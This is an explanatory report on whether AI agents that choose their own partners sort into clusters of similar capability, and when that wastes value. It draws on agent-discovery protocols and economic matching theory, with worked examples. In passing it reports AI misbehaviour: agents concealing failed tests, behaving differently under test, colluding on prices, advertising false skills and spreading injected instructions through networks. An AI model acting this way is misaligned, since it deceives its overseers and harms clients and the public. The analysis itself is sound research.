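# Will AI agents that choose their collaborators sort into separate clusters, and when is that harmful?

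## How AI agents come to choose their partners, and what sorting means

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps without a person directing each one. Google Cloud describes an agent's work as doing particular tasks on its own, using software tools, and working with other agents. For example, an agent that arranges business trips might hand the flights to one agent and the visa forms to another. In the simplest systems, a human designer chooses the flight agent in advance, but in a growing number of systems the first agent chooses it while working.

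If each agent picks the most capable or trustworthy partner it can get, agents may end up working with others about as capable or trustworthy as themselves. This pattern is called *sorting*. Economists, who have long studied it in marriage and hiring, call it positive assortative matching. Whether AI agents sort depends partly on how much real choice they have and what they can find out about each other.

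### Who does the choosing

Designers have gradually handed the choice of partners to the agents themselves. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* describes a system in which one agent, the orchestrator, splits up a job and hands parts of it to subagents. The developer can list up to 20 ready-made subagents, each with its own model, instructions and tools, and the orchestrator decides when to call each one. The orchestrator can also define new subagents as it works, unless the developer switches that option off. The choice depends mostly on text. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model decides when to delegate by reading each subagent's description.

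One way for agents from different companies to find each other is Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google published in April 2025 and that more than 150 organisations now support, according to Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a small file with its identity, skills, address and login method. In the process that *We Have All the Cards* (2026), a security paper, describes, a user gives the orchestrator a task and one or more addresses. The orchestrator fetches the cards, copies their free text into its language model's context, and uses it to decide whether to call the other agent. If it does, that agent does the work and sends back the result.

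So how freely an orchestrator can choose its partners depends on where it gets their addresses. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three sources. The developer can write the addresses into the program, the orchestrator can check a standard path on a web domain it already knows, or it can query a registry, a searchable directory, for something like "agents that generate images". Registries widen the pool the most. In June 2026 Google announced Agentic Resource Discovery, a specification for catalogues and registries that agents search while running. Microsoft, which is developing it with Google and others, describes a finder that lets GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, discover and call agents for the task at hand. With such a tool, nobody has to draw up a shortlist beforehand.

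### What the chooser sees

An agent choosing a partner mostly sees what the candidates say about themselves. Ghumare explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller can't see its model, memory, tools or plan. The caller reads the skills on the other agent's card, and Ghumare tells builders that the examples listed there are "closer to product copy than to documentation". The directory in Google Cloud's *Search for agents, tools, and skills* uses the same material, and a keyword search checks an agent's name, identifier and description, plus the names, descriptions and tags of its skills. None of those fields records how the agent's last job went. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) points out that a malicious agent can list a valuable skill, such as financial advice, simply to attract work.

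An agent could instead choose partners by their *reputation*, meaning what others believe about their reliability based on their past conduct. Marketplaces have begun to collect this information. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX unveiled a marketplace for AI agents in June 2026. In its announcement, quoted in The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), OKX promises that an agent's reputation builds up in one place, regardless of how the agent did the work or how the client paid.

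Such records are not always reliable. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined ERC-8004, a public system that stores agents' identities and their clients' feedback on blockchains. On the three blockchains they studied, it received more than 170,000 registrations between late January and mid-May 2026. Depending on the blockchain, only 3%, 4% or 15% of registrations came with a valid file and at least one working service. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers behaved like coordinated fake accounts. With those reviewers' ratings removed, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum had no valid feedback left, compared with 78% and 87% on the other two blockchains. Faking or ruining a reputation typically cost less than six cents.

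Agents can only sort by a quality they can detect. With poor information, they may sort by how good potential partners look, or hardly sort at all. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), which simulated a market with AI agents on both sides, found that models were biased towards the first proposal they received, even though the order in which proposals arrive has nothing to do with the seller's quality. Newer models may compare offers more carefully, but they can still judge a partner only by its card and ratings.

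### Links, types and sorting

We can represent agents and their working ties as a network, where each agent is a point and each tie is a line, or *link*, between two points. The simplest useful model assumes that both agents must agree to form a link and that either can end it. A2A roughly fits this model because its tasks can end in rejection or cancellation. Anthropic's subagents fit it poorly because the orchestrator makes all the choices.

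An agent's *type* is the trait that makes it a better or worse partner, which is capability in some settings and trustworthiness in others. A network is *sorted* when agents link mostly with others of similar type. It is *segregated* when no link joins agents of different types.

In a simple example, four agents write software. Two are strong and two are weak, and each has room for one partner. All four prefer a strong partner. The strong agents pick each other, which leaves the weak agents to pair up. The network is now segregated by ability, although none of the agents cares about similarity.

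*Homophily*, a preference for partners like oneself, would have produced the same two pairs, so nobody could tell the two explanations apart from the finished network alone. To distinguish them, a researcher could have a strong agent invite a weak one to team up. The weak agent would accept if it wanted the best partner and decline if it preferred partners like itself.

Wang, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Birds of a Feather*, separated the two motives differently, using personality as the trait. Their host agents each picked one partner from six candidates whose descriptions differed only in personality, and the prompt stated that all six were equally capable. A conscientious host that picks a conscientious partner for a planning task may favour its own kind, or may just consider conscientiousness useful for planning. Wang and colleagues therefore first recorded the choices of hosts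 with no assigned personality, which picked the conscientious candidate in 69% of trials, and looked for homophily only above that baseline. They found none, and hosts with an assigned personality chose their own kind less often than chance. The experiment used a single small model and tested personality rather than capability, but the result is a reason not to assume homophily wherever similar agents work together.

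Sorting can happen even without any preference. When one of Anthropic's orchestrators defines a subagent on the spot, the subagent runs on the same model as the orchestrator and has the same tools. By default, then, orchestrators get subagents about as strong as themselves. A developer who lists ready-made agents can mix models instead. One example in the documentation puts Claude Opus 5.5 in charge and gives code review to the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.

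The story of the four programmers also depends on scarcity. If a strong agent could work with everyone who asked, the weak agents would not have to work with each other. This is more plausible for AI agents than for human workers because software is easy to duplicate, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes. But somebody has to pay for the computing power each copy uses, and Anthropic caps delegation at 25 subagent threads in a session. Some scarcity is likely to remain, particularly of the most expensive models.

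### Capability and trustworthiness

An agent's capability is what it can do, and its trustworthiness is what it will do when it could gain by cheating or cause harm. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* draws a similar line between capabilities and propensities, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways. Its clearest example is an agent that is able to deceive but seldom does. It counts an agent as trustworthy if the agent keeps commitments even at a cost and avoids making commitments it may not be able to keep. Meeting that last requirement depends partly on capability, since an agent must know its limits to avoid overpromising. Even so, an agent can easily have one trait without the other. For example, a brilliant coding agent may conceal a failed test that a mediocre one would have reported.

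Capability is also easier to check than good behaviour. A client can test capability with a sample job, but good behaviour on that job proves less, because the agent may have had nothing to gain by cheating. The Cooperative AI Foundation also cites evidence that language models behave differently when they recognise a test. Technical safeguards mostly address a narrower problem. *InterSAGE* (2026), a proposed protocol, would let a caller verify an agent's identity, the signed credentials behind its claimed skills, and whether its permissions match. That should keep out impostors, but an agent with valid credentials can still cheat.

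In joint work, nearly every agent gains from a more capable partner, but it isn't obvious which agents want a trustworthy one. A dishonest agent might do best with an honest partner, who is easier to exploit, or might look for another dishonest agent to help with a job that honest agents would refuse. We therefore can't infer much about whether agents sort by trustworthiness from evidence that they sort by capability.

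### Harmful to whom?

A pattern of links can be "socially harmful" in the sense that the agents produce less in total than they could, counting whatever goes to the people and firms they work for. Suppose that among the four programmers, the strong pair produces 10 units, the weak pair produces 2, and a mixed pair would produce 7. The sorted network then produces 12 units, while two mixed pairs would produce 14. If partners split the proceeds evenly, a strong agent gets 5 units with a strong partner and 3.5 with a weak one, so the strong agents stay together and 2 units are lost, unless the weak agents can persuade them to switch with a side payment. If a mixed pair produced only 4 units, sorting would be better, with 12 units against 8, a case economists call complementarity.

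Harm can also mean damage to people outside the network. Two excellent pricing agents that jointly keep prices high waste nothing from their owners' point of view, but their customers pay more. Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of multi-agent systems into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate; in conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate; in collusion, agents cooperate when the rest of us would rather they did not. Miscoordination and conflict mostly waste value, though a conflict between military agents would also hurt bystanders. Collusion harms outsiders because the agents work together so well.

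Either kind of harm can spread far beyond the two agents where it starts. Hammond and colleagues discuss this as a network effect, meaning a consequence of both the agents' properties and the pattern of links between them. Testing a single agent can miss such effects. In a small experiment, they had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The model could answer about 96% of factual questions correctly from the text at the start, but under 60% by the eighth rewrite. They also cite work in which a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents, in a number of steps that grew only logarithmically with the size of the network. Where many agents run on the same few models, they share the same flaws and may all fail together, which is directly relevant to clusters of similar agents.

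Hammond and colleagues come closest to describing sorting when they discuss network rewiring, in which the links between agents change. AI systems may come to deal with other AIs more than with humans, because AIs are available, quick and cheap, or because the systems are biased toward them. A gradual change in links can then tip the whole network into behaving differently. They call this a kind of "preferential attachment", a term network scientists generally use for new links going to points that already have many. That process produces hubs rather than clusters of similar agents. If every weak agent links to the same strong one, links are concentrated on one agent, but the agents haven't sorted by strength. Hammond and colleagues recommend watching for clusters of AI agents and using simulations to find out whether AIs have systematic preferences among partners. They wrote in February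 2025, when they described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare, and they left open whether agents free to choose would cluster by type.

Does sorting arise when agents pick their own partners? Does it last when any agent can drop a partner and any two can agree to team up? Does it harm the agents and their owners, or other people?

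## When choosing the most capable partner leads to sorting

When partners can bargain over how to share what they earn, strong agents pair up if two same-type pairs produce more in total than two mixed pairs. Without bargaining, strong agents pair up because every agent wants the best partner available, so the best choose each other even when this lowers the total. Economists worked out both cases for marriage and hiring decades ago. Their simplest models count only what each pair produces and leave out *spillovers*, the value an agent gets from the agents its partners are linked to.

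### When partners can pay each other

In *A Theory of Marriage* (1973), the economist Gary Becker asked who would marry whom if everyone looked for the mate who left them best off. In his model, each couple produces an "output", which includes children and companionship as well as money, and the partners can divide it however they like. A less attractive partner can therefore compensate the other by accepting a smaller share, which amounts to a side payment.

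Becker gives an example with two men and two women. The first man would produce 8 units with the first woman and 4 with the second. The second man would produce 9 with the first woman and 7 with the second. The second man and the first woman are the most productive couple, but if they marry, the other two produce only 4, for a total of 13. If the first man instead marries the first woman and the second man marries the second woman, the total is 8 + 7 = 15, and Becker shows that this arrangement lasts. For example, if the first couple splits its 8 units into 3 for him and 5 for her, and the second splits its 7 into 5 for him and 2 for her, the second man and the first woman already have 10 units between them. Marrying each other would produce only 9, which can't make them both better off.

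More generally, if partners can divide their output freely, any arrangement that falls short of the highest possible total leaves two people who would both gain by pairing up. Legros and Newman (2000) prove this in *Monotone Matching in Perfect and Imperfect Worlds* for a setting where anyone can pair with anyone. That setting is closer to the situation of AI agents than one where men pair with women.

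So with free division, the strong pair up if that arrangement has the highest total. Write Z(H,H) for what two strong agents produce together, Z(L,L) for two weak ones and Z(H,L) for a mixed pair. With two agents of each type, sorting wins if

Z(H,H) + Z(L,L) > 2Z(H,L).

This is complementarity, which economists also call supermodularity. An improvement in one partner is worth more when the other partner is better. When capability varies continuously, *Assortative matching with network spillovers* (Bjerre-Nielsen, 2020) writes this condition as a positive cross-derivative, ∂²Z/∂x∂y > 0, where x and y are the partners' capabilities.

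For example, let strong agents have capability 3 and weak ones 1, and let a pair produce Z = 2xy, where x and y are the partners' capabilities. Two strong agents then make 18 units, two weak ones make 2, and a mixed pair makes 6. With two agents of each type, sorting gives 18 + 2 = 20 and mixing gives 6 + 6 = 12. A weak agent can't attract a strong partner by offering it a larger share. The weak agent earns 1 unit with another weak agent, so it could offer at most 5 of a mixed pair's 6 units, and the strong agent already earns 9 with another strong agent.

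Sorting needs a strong agent to be worth more to another strong agent than to a weak one. It isn't enough that everyone prefers a capable partner. Suppose a pair's output were just the sum of its members' capabilities, x + y. A strong agent would then add 2 units more than a weak one to any team. If partners split output equally, every agent would want a strong partner. But the strong agent could demand those 2 extra units from any partner, and then nobody would care whom they worked with. Total output would be 8 units whether the agents sorted or mixed.

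Bjerre-Nielsen finds that complementarity still leads to a general pattern of sorting when each agent can have several partners, up to a fixed limit, as long as there are no spillovers.

### Which AI work has complementarity?

Whether two agents' capabilities are complements depends largely on what happens when one of them makes a mistake. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) analyses the case where one mistake can ruin the whole product. The title refers to the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. In Kremer's model, making a product takes several tasks, and a worker's skill q is the average share of the product's value that survives their task. Output is proportional to all the q's multiplied together, and two mediocre workers can't replace one good one. A firm whose other workers are excellent has the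 most to lose from a careless one, so it bids the most for the next excellent worker.

Much work by AI agents has this form. One agent cleans a set of data, another runs the analysis, and if either makes a mistake, the result is useless. But agents also check each other's work, and then one agent's mistake does harm only if the other misses it. Kremer gives the human example of a cockpit where one pilot backs up the other, and notes that the best arrangement there pairs the most skilled pilots with the least skilled.

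Suppose a strong agent does its part correctly 90% of the time and a weak one 50%. The chain succeeds only if both agents do their parts correctly. In the checking job, one agent does the work and the other repairs any mistake it catches, so the job fails only if both fail. If each pair does 100 jobs and mistakes are independent, the number done correctly is as follows.

| Pairing | Chain of two steps | Worker and checker |
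|---|---|---|
| Two strong agents | 81 | 99 |
| One strong, one weak | 45 | 95 |
| Two weak agents | 25 | 75 |
| Total from sorted pairs | 106 | 174 |
| Total from mixed pairs | 90 | 190 |

Sorting gains 16 jobs in the chain and loses 16 in the checking job. Both numbers come from the square of the gap in reliability, (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. In the checking job, replacing a weak partner with a strong one saves only 4 jobs for a strong agent but 20 for a weak agent, so strong checkers help more when paired with weak workers.

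Real agents' mistakes are often correlated. Two copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so they check each other less well than the table suggests, which strengthens the case for mixing. In a chain, shared mistakes do less harm, because once the first agent has ruined a job, a second mistake can't make it worse.

Small differences in reliability compound over long chains of steps. If two agents split a ten-step job equally, and strong agents get 99% of steps right while weak agents get 90%, then two strong agents finish about 90 of 100 jobs without an error, a mixed pair 56, and two weak agents 35. Over 100 jobs per pair, the two sorted pairs together complete about 125 jobs without an error, while two mixed pairs complete 112. Kremer uses this effect to explain why modest differences in skill could produce enormous differences in wages between countries.

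Mixing strong and weak agents in a chain can be better, however, if somebody inspects the work between steps. Kremer's example is Rembrandt's workshop, where assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt added the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. In Kremer's model of such processes, the most skilled workers take the last steps, because a mistake there destroys more valuable material. For example, ten weak agents and five strong ones might each have time for one step, with the same reliability as before (50% for weak agents and 90% for strong ones). If the weak agents all take the first step, they produce five good drafts on average, which the strong agents turn into 4.5 finished jobs. If each type worked only with its own and divided its time optimally between the two steps, the total would be about 3.8. For AI agents, the inspection might be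 an automatic test that rejects faulty code before an expensive model works on it.

The roles within a pair may also be unequal. An orchestrator, for example, probably needs more ability than its subagents. Kremer and Maskin developed a model of unequal tasks in *Wage Inequality and Segregation by Skill* (1996), after observing that wage inequality in the United States, Britain and France had grown as high- and low-skill workers increasingly worked in different firms. As Legros and Newman describe the model, a pair produces a²b units, where a is the ability of the partner in the more demanding role and b is the ability of the other. If two agents have ability 3 and two have ability 2, two mixed pairs make 18 units each, or 36 in total, while sorted pairs make 27 and 8, or 35 in total. If the weaker agents have ability 1 instead, mixed pairs make 18 in total and sorted pairs make 28. Under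 this formula, mixing produces more whenever the weaker agent has more than about 62% of the stronger one's ability. We might therefore expect a strong orchestrator to work with a slightly weaker subagent but not with a much weaker one.

Even when the work has complementarity, rules about who may do it can lead agents to mix instead of sorting. Legros and Newman consider firms that can borrow money only if their output is high enough. A client that accepts only work above some standard would have a similar effect. Suppose two agents have capability 3, two have capability 2, and a pair with capabilities x and y produces xy. Sorting yields 9 + 4 = 13 and mixing yields 6 + 6 = 12. If clients refuse anything below 5, the weak pair earns nothing, so sorting yields 9 while mixing still yields 12. The weak agents will then accept a small share of the output to work with a strong partner, and mixed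 pairs form.

All of this assumes that agents can tell who is strong. Kremer also considers firms that can see only workers' scores on an imperfect test of skill. These firms group workers with equal scores, so some careless workers end up among careful ones. Each worker's pay then depends partly on everyone else's skill, so others get part of the benefit of learning, and everyone learns too little. If ratings were as easy to fake as those on some current agent registries, developers would have a similarly weak reason to pay for a more reliable agent.

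### When partners can't pay each other

Becker thought readers would question the assumption of free division more than any other. A couple can't divide some of what it produces, such as children, and one partner may be unable to enforce a promised share of the rest. He therefore also worked out the opposite extreme, in which each person receives a fixed fraction of their couple's output. The two people who would be most productive together then choose each other, since neither can do better elsewhere. The most productive pair among those who remain does the same, and so on. If a more capable partner always raises output, this leads to complete sorting, with or without complementarity. In Becker's example with two men and two women, the couple that produces 9 units now marries, and total output drops from 15 to 13.

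The four programmers from the earlier example are in the same position. If a mixed pair produced 8 units instead of 7, while the strong pair still produced 10 and the weak pair 2, the strong programmers would still stay together under equal shares, and the loss would grow to 4 units.

Payments would solve the problem. A weak agent earns 1 unit with its current partner, so it could offer a strong agent up to 7 of the 8 units a mixed pair makes, and the strong agent would accept anything over 5. If each strong agent gets 5.5 units and each weak agent gets 2.5, all four are better off. This arrangement is also stable, because the two strong agents get 11 units in total and would make only 10 together. Sorting can therefore waste value even without spillovers, here because the weak agents can't pay strong ones to work with them.

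The checking job in the table works the same way. If partners share the credit equally, a strong agent gets credit for 49.5 correct jobs with a strong partner and 47.5 with a weak one. Each strong agent therefore gets credit for two more jobs by choosing a strong partner, but the four agents together complete 16 fewer correctly.

A weaker AI agent can sometimes attract partners by offering better terms. If it sells its services, it can cut its price. But a discount won't help if the orchestrator choosing subagents is instructed only to get the best result. Two agents that get joint credit for a finished job, and can't transfer any of it to each other, are close to Becker's case of fixed shares.

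It is hard to tell which process sorted a population by looking only at the result. Becker's theory predicted that, when partners can freely divide their gains, people with high wages would marry people with low wages, other things equal, because one partner could then specialise in paid work and the other in the household. But in his sample of American couples, the wages of husbands and wives were positively correlated after he controlled for age and schooling, at 0.32 for white couples and 0.24 for black couples. Fixed shares could explain this result, which he called "troublesome", but so could his sample, which included only couples in which both partners had jobs, and he left the question open.

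Sometimes partners can pay each other only a limited amount. Legros and Newman study this using moral hazard, where a partner can slack off unnoticed. Two partners of abilities a and b produce ab, but only if both work hard, which costs each of them 1 unit. They can pay for monitoring that catches a slacker with probability q, and anyone caught receives nothing. If q is 50%, a partner whose pay is y ends up with y − 1 by working and y/2 on average by slacking, so the pay must be at least 2 to make working worthwhile. In general, it must be at least 1/q.

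This minimum limits what a weak agent can offer. If it gave up more of its share, it would have too little to lose from being caught, and it would slack. Legros and Newman prove that agents in this model always pair with their equals. In one numerical example, the least able agents end up doing nothing, because two of them together can't produce enough to cover both the monitoring and the pay that keeps them working. A planner who paired the most able agents with the least able would raise net output by 16%, from 3.85 units to 4.47, mostly by putting the idle ones to work. The strong agents would be worse off, and the weak ones couldn't compensate them without losing their own reason to work. Something similar could happen between AI agents if an owner can save on computing power by having its agent think less carefully than its partner expects.

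### Teams that any agent can leave

AI agents often work in teams of more than two. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) models these teams as a hedonic game, in which each player cares only about who else is in its own group. Each agent has scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A team's score on each skill is that of its best member, and its value is the average of the three scores minus a coordination penalty of 0.15 × k^1.3 for a team of k agents. The members share this value equally and can't transfer any of it to each other. A team needs only one expert in each skill, so two agents with the same strengths largely duplicate each other. This makes the model more like the checking job than the chain.

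Guo and colleagues call a set of teams stable if no agent would rather join another team or work alone. A stable set doesn't always exist. In their example, agents have a single skill, and a strong agent scores 1 while a weak one scores 0.4. Alone, the strong agent earns 0.85 and the weak one earns 0.25, but together they earn about 0.32 each. The weak agent therefore joins the strong one, the strong one leaves, and the weak one follows it again. This cycle never ends because an agent can join a team without the members' consent. If both agents had to agree to work together, the strong agent would refuse and the two would stay apart.

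Guo and colleagues guarantee stability under several conditions. Any move that benefits the agent who makes it must also raise the total value of all the teams, which isn't true in the chase example. Replacing a member with one at least as good at everything must never lower a team's value. Agents must also judge teams accurately enough that their largest possible error in estimating a payoff is less than half the smallest difference between any two distinct payoffs. Under these conditions, a stable set of teams exists, and agents who keep making moves that benefit them will reach one.

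The language models that Guo and colleagues tested fell well short of the required accuracy. The researchers estimated ε at 0.14 to 0.22, while δ was only about 0.08. They therefore derived a second, weaker result based on how consistently an agent gives the same answer when asked again. Under that result, the chance of reaching stable teams in their experiment was at least 35%.

The experiment used six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. The agents formed teams to answer a question, and at most one agent could change teams in each round, for up to 30 rounds. When the researchers simply asked the agents for their preferences, 41.8% of the runs ended with no agent wanting to move. Asking them to reason step by step raised this to 58.4%. A prompt that led them through each team's skills, gaps and the effort of coordinating raised it to 73.2%,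 and their answers also became more consistent. With that prompt, the mixed group scored 0.81 for accuracy, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 for groups running on a single model. This is some evidence that mixing models with different strengths helps.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about stability. Guo and colleagues counted teams as stable if the agents said they didn't want to move, whether or not moving would have raised their payoffs. Under the paper's formula, each of these six agents would get a payoff between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.19 in a pair, and even less in a larger team. The only stable outcome under the formula is for all six to work alone, yet the agents formed teams with about two members on average. Their overall abilities were also very similar, with average scores between 0.66 and 0.72, so the experiment couldn't show whether strong agents would turn weak ones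 away.

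## Why a sorted network can last and still waste value

When partners can pay each other and only their direct output counts, agents who choose freely reach the highest possible total value. With spillovers, they may fall short of it. If an agent also gains from its partners' partners, a new link benefits agents who have no say in whether it forms. The two agents who decide consider only their own gains, so they may turn down a link that would raise total value.

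Bjerre-Nielsen shows that this can keep strong and weak agents in separate clusters when joining the clusters would be better overall. His model combines Becker's theory of sorting with Jackson and Wolinsky's theory of network formation from *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (1996).

### Value from a partner's partners

In Jackson and Wolinsky's "connections model", an agent gains value from everyone it can reach through the network, though less from those more steps away, and loses value only for its own links. Suppose there are four agents, and each gains 0.5 units from a direct partner and 0.25 from an agent two steps away, and loses 0.6 for each of its links. The best network links one agent in the middle to the other three. Each outer agent gains 0.5 from the middle agent and 0.25 from each of the other two outer agents, and loses 0.6 for its link, which leaves 0.4.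 The middle agent gains 1.5 from its three partners and loses 1.8 for its links. The network is worth 0.9 in total, but the middle agent is left with a net loss of 0.3 and would do better to cut its links.

Payments from the outer agents would save this network, but payments don't always work. Jackson and Wolinsky prove that no rule for sharing value can always keep a best network together if the rule treats identical agents alike and leaves each cluster's value inside that cluster. In one version of their three-agent proof, one link produces 1 unit of value, two links produce 1.1 and three links produce 1, so two links are best. The agent in the middle must then get at least 0.5, because it could cut one link and split 1 unit evenly with its remaining partner. That leaves at most 0.3 for each of the other two. They get more by linking to each other, because all three agents then get a third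 of a unit, so they add the link and the total falls from 1.1 to 1.

Jackson and Wolinsky call a network *pairwise stable* if no agent gains by cutting a link and no two unlinked agents would agree to add one. A network is *efficient* if no feasible network has a higher total value. In both examples above, the efficient network isn't stable.

The connections model alone can't explain lasting separation, though. Jackson and Wolinsky prove that when agents are identical and can form any number of links, a stable network has at most one cluster of linked agents. A link worth keeping for an agent in a cluster is worth even more to an outsider, who would also gain access to the partner's other partners. Members of two separate clusters would therefore always want to link. To get clusters that stay apart, Bjerre-Nielsen adds differences in type and a limit on each agent's number of links.

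### Six agents who stay apart

In Bjerre-Nielsen's model, links have no direct cost, but each agent can have only up to a fixed number of them, so adding a partner may mean dropping an old one. Linked agents can pay each other. In the simpler of the model's two versions, an indirect connection is worth a fraction d of a direct link between the same two agents, no matter how many steps it takes.

Bjerre-Nielsen needs a stricter definition of pairwise stability than Jackson and Wolinsky's because agents may have no room for more links. Under Jackson and Wolinsky's definition, almost any network in which all agents are at capacity would count as stable, since nobody could add a link. Bjerre-Nielsen's definition also lets agents swap partners. A network is pairwise stable if no agent gains by cutting links and no two agents gain jointly by linking to each other and dropping other links.

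His main example has three strong agents and three weak ones, each of which can have at most two links. Suppose strong agents have capability 3, weak agents have capability 1, and each agent in a link gets the product of the two capabilities. Each agent then gets 9 from a link between strong agents, 3 from a mixed link and 1 from a link between weak agents. Suppose also that indirect connections are worth 15% of direct ones, so d = 0.15.

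If the agents sort, the strong ones form one triangle and the weak ones another. Each strong agent gets 18 and each weak agent gets 2, for a total of 60. Two strong agents could instead cut their link, two weak agents could do the same, and these four could form two links between strong and weak agents. All six agents would then form a ring, with the strong on one side and the weak on the other. The mixed links are *bridges*, which join agents of different types and connect otherwise separate clusters.

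| Agent | Two triangles | Ring with two bridges | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, with a bridge (two agents) | 18 | 14.25 | −3.75 |
| Strong, without a bridge | 18 | 19.35 | +1.35 |
| Weak, with a bridge (two agents) | 2 | 5.05 | +3.05 |
| Weak, without a bridge | 2 | 3.35 | +1.35 |
| All six agents | 60 | 61.3 | +1.3 |

For example, a strong agent with a bridge gets 9 from its strong partner and 3 from its weak one. It also gets 15% of 9 from the other strong agent and 15% of 3 from each of the other two weak agents, for a total of 14.25.

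The ring is worth more than the triangles, but no pair will start building it. When a strong and a weak agent form the first bridge, their combined value falls from 20 units to 19.3. The weak agent gains 3.05, which isn't enough to compensate the strong agent for losing 3.75, so the pair would need a payment from someone else. The two agents without bridges gain 1.35 each and give up nothing, but they can't contribute, because the model only allows payments between two linked agents, as part of a deal about their own link.

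In this example, even agents who cared only about the total would leave the triangles alone unless four of them moved together. With just one bridge, the total is only 56.2, because the two agents who lost a partner each have an empty slot. The total rises above 60 only once those two also link to each other.

The ring also wouldn't last if somebody built it. The two strong agents with bridges could drop them, link to each other again and get 18 each, so each would stay only if its weak partner gave it at least 3.75. The two weak agents could also drop their bridges, link to each other and get 2 each, so neither would give more than 3.05 to keep its strong partner.

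*Sorting in Networks* (Bjerre-Nielsen, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, likens the missing bridges to a public good that too few people contribute to. The comparison fits because everyone in both clusters can use a bridge, but only two agents give something up for it. The loss here is about 2% of the ring's total, but it can be larger with more agents.

### How strong the spillovers must be

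Sorting wastes value only when spillovers are neither too weak nor too strong. If indirect connections are worth very little, the strong do best to work with the strong, as in Becker's theory. If they are worth a lot, a strong and a weak agent will form a bridge for their own benefit. Both limits depend on how much complementarity there is, which we can measure by

K = [Z(H,H) + Z(L,L)] / [2Z(H,L)] − 1.

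As before, Z is the total value of a link to its two members. K is the proportion by which the value of two same-type links exceeds that of two mixed links. In the example, K is 20/12 − 1, or two thirds.

Consider the first pair to form a bridge. Each agent drops a partner of its own type but can still reach it indirectly, so it loses only a fraction 1 − d of that link's value. Together the two lose (1 − d)(K + 1)Z(H,L). They gain a mixed link worth Z(H,L), and each also reaches two more agents of the other type, which adds 2dZ(H,L). They will refuse the bridge as long as

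(1 − d)(K + 1) > 1 + 2d, which means d < K/(K + 3).

Now take the whole network. Moving from the triangles to the ring removes two same-type links, at a loss of 2(1 − d)(K + 1)Z(H,L). There are nine ways to pair a strong agent with a weak one. The ring links two of those pairs directly and connects the other seven indirectly, so it is better than the triangles when

2 + 7d > 2(1 − d)(K + 1), which means d > K/(K + 4.5).

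With K at two thirds, these thresholds are 0.182 and 0.129. If d is below 0.129, segregation is efficient. If d is above 0.182, segregation breaks down. Between 0.129 and 0.182, it lasts and wastes value. (The accepted manuscript of Bjerre-Nielsen's paper prints K/(K + 1) as the stability threshold in this example, but its own inequality and its general formula both give K/(K + 3). It also has one inequality sign the wrong way round in its theorem on efficiency, as the proof makes clear.)

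Without payments, the wasteful range is much wider. A strong agent then compares only its own gains and losses. It gives up 9(1 − d) and gets 3(1 + 2d), so it refuses a weak partner until d reaches 0.4. The total value of each network is the same as before, so sorting wastes value when d is between 0.129 and 0.4. AI agents that get only joint credit for a job would be in this position.

Bjerre-Nielsen proves similar results for groups of other sizes, with payments between partners. If there are two types and spillovers are below the stability threshold, every pairwise stable network is segregated, so only sorted networks can last. When spillovers are above the efficiency threshold, the best network has exactly two bridges, because any more would replace further same-type links without connecting anyone new.

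These results require each type to have more members than an agent has room for partners. Each agent must also have room for at least two, and the numbers must allow everyone to fill all their slots within their own type. (Three agents with room for one partner each couldn't do that.)

### What happens in larger groups

A bridge between larger groups gives each of its two members access to more agents, but the number of pairs it connects grows even faster. With n agents of each type, Bjerre-Nielsen's formulas become

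- sorting is inefficient when d > K/(K + n²/2)
- sorting is unstable when d > K/(K + n).

If K stays at two thirds, the thresholds fall as follows.

| Agents of each type | Sorting wastes value above | Sorting breaks down above |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.129 | 0.182 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.063 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.007 |

Suppose there are ten agents of each type, with the same capabilities and two links each as before, and d is 0.05. The sorted network is worth 235 units and the network with two bridges is worth 257.4, so sorting wastes almost 9% of what the agents could have. With two bridges, the sixteen agents without one would each gain 1.5 units. Yet the first pair to bridge would lose 0.8 units between them, even though their bridge would raise the total by 16.7. Agents that all worked for one owner and had instructions to maximise the total would build that bridge, but agents that each looked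 after their own results would not.

Bjerre-Nielsen concludes that the scope for wasteful sorting widens as the population grows. This is true of the ratio between the two thresholds, which rises from 1.4 with three agents of each type to about 50 with a hundred of each. But both thresholds also approach zero as the population grows, so for any given strength of spillovers, large enough groups will connect without help. At d = 0.15, where the six agents were stuck, a strong and a weak agent from groups of ten would choose to form a bridge.

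The formulas also assume that an agent fifty steps away is worth as much as an agent two steps away. In Bjerre-Nielsen's other version of the model, value falls with each step, so an agent two steps away is worth a fraction d of a direct partner, an agent three steps away is worth d², and so on. This makes bridges less attractive. In the six-agent example, the ring now becomes worth more than the triangles at a d of about 0.17, and the first pair would bridge at about 0.23. Sorting can still last and waste value, and Bjerre-Nielsen proves this for a class of networks with groups of equal size whose members can reach each other in as few steps as possible.

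But in a very large population, fading can make the loss disappear. An agent with room for three partners can have at most 3 agents one step away, 6 two steps away, 12 three steps away, and so on. If d is 0.2, together these are worth as much as five direct partners (3 + 1.2 + 0.48 + …). When there are enough strong agents, a strong agent can fill all these places with others like itself. A bridge then only puts weak agents where strong ones could have been, which lowers the average value per agent when there is complementarity.

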